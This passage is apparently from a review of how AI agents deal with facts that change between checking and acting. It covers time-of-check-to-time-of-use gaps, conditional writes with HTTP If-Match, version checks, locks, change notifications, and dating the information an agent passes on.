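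In a larger simulated task, attacking a computer network, the differences in score were too uncertain to show which method was better. Removing the prediction step made little difference in either task, as expected when the hidden state stays the same. The paper's abstract lists six alternative methods, ten variations of the engine and a replication with an open model, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the alternatives and three of the variations, and did not run the replication. The engine also requires someone to supply T, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding the rate of change.

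### Making the check part of the action

A fact can change between the moment an agent checks it and the moment the agent acts on it, even if the gap is short. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". At a rate of 0.02 changes per minute, the risk of a change during a five-second gap is about 0.17 percent, so an agent that takes 1,000 such actions should expect one or two failures. An attacker can time a change to fall within the gap, so a low average rate doesn't make the action safe.

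The system that carries out the action can close the gap by doing the check itself. Suppose the assistant wants to change the time of an appointment:

1. It reads the calendar entry, which is at version 7.
2. It sends the new time with the condition "only if the entry is still at version 7".
3. The calendar service compares the versions and saves the edit in one step that no other edit can interrupt.
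4. If somebody has edited the entry in the meantime, the service refuses, and the assistant has to read it again.

This is a *conditional write*. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web services use, supports it. A server can attach a tag to a document, and a program changing the document sends the tag back in a header called If-Match. If the document has changed since the tag was issued, the server rejects the request with the error "412 Precondition Failed". A coding agent's editing tool can do something similar by recording a file's modification time or a fingerprint of its contents when the agent reads it, and rejecting an edit if the recorded value no longer matches. Unless the tool also prevents other programs from writing, one could still change the file in the short time between the tool's check and its write.

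A version check on the record being written doesn't cover other facts that the agent relied on. In Kadu and colleagues' insurance example, the agent approved a payment for a claim, but the limit that had changed was in the policy record. A check on the claim's version would have passed. To catch the change, the write would also have to depend on the policy's version, and one system would have to control both records. A conditional write doesn't help with the café appointment, because sending directions doesn't edit the calendar, and an ordinary messaging service can't check whether the calendar entry has changed.

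In such cases, the agent can sometimes avoid passing on the old value. It can send the colleague a link to the calendar entry, which shows the current location when opened. Likewise, the claims system could accept an instruction to pay up to the current limit, then look up that limit when it pays.

Version checks also can't detect changes that nobody has entered, such as a new meeting place agreed by phone. They can refuse an edit just because somebody has corrected a spelling mistake. A fingerprint misses a value that changed and then changed back, but a version number records both edits. After a refusal, a careless agent may fetch the new version number and resend the same edit, which the service will accept. The agent therefore has to reconsider its decision before retrying.

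In 1982, McDermott mentioned another safeguard, in which somebody who needs the stove to stay on for longer than usual puts up a sign asking others to leave it alone, and it stays on as long as the sign is up. A software *lock* similarly keeps other programs from changing a file or record. Some locks, like the sign, work only if others check for them, and no lock on a calendar entry can stop a burst pipe from closing the café. Locks also make other programs wait. Many systems let locks expire so that a crashed program can't block everyone, but a slow agent may then act after its lock has expired.

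### Being told about changes

An agent can arrange to be notified when something changes instead of checking repeatedly. Dean and Kanazawa planned something like this for their robot foreman. When the planner committed to a schedule, it would identify the reasons for that decision, such as the order in which the trucks arrived, and start a process to monitor them. If the reasons weakened enough, it would reconsider the schedule. Modern services can send a message when a record changes, and operating systems can notify a program when a file changes.

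Notices reduce the need for checks but don't remove it. If the agent immediately receives and uses notices of 95 percent of changes, the changes it isn't told about occur at a rate of 0.001 per minute instead of 0.02. With the costs used earlier, the agent can then wait about 105 minutes before checking, instead of 5.3.

A notice can still arrive after the agent has acted, or a filter like the one in the phone world of Froger and colleagues may hold it back. If the connection fails, the agent receives no notices, just as it would if nothing had changed. A regular signal that the connection is working lets the agent tell these cases apart. The language model may also fail to act on a notice it has received, as happened in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The surrounding program can reduce this risk by delaying any planned action that depends on the changed record until the agent has read that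 record again.

When an agent can't check again, wait for a notice or make its action conditional, it can at least say when it got its information. The message "At nine o'clock, the calendar listed the café" remains true even if the appointment later moves, and it gives the colleague a reason to confirm the location before setting out.
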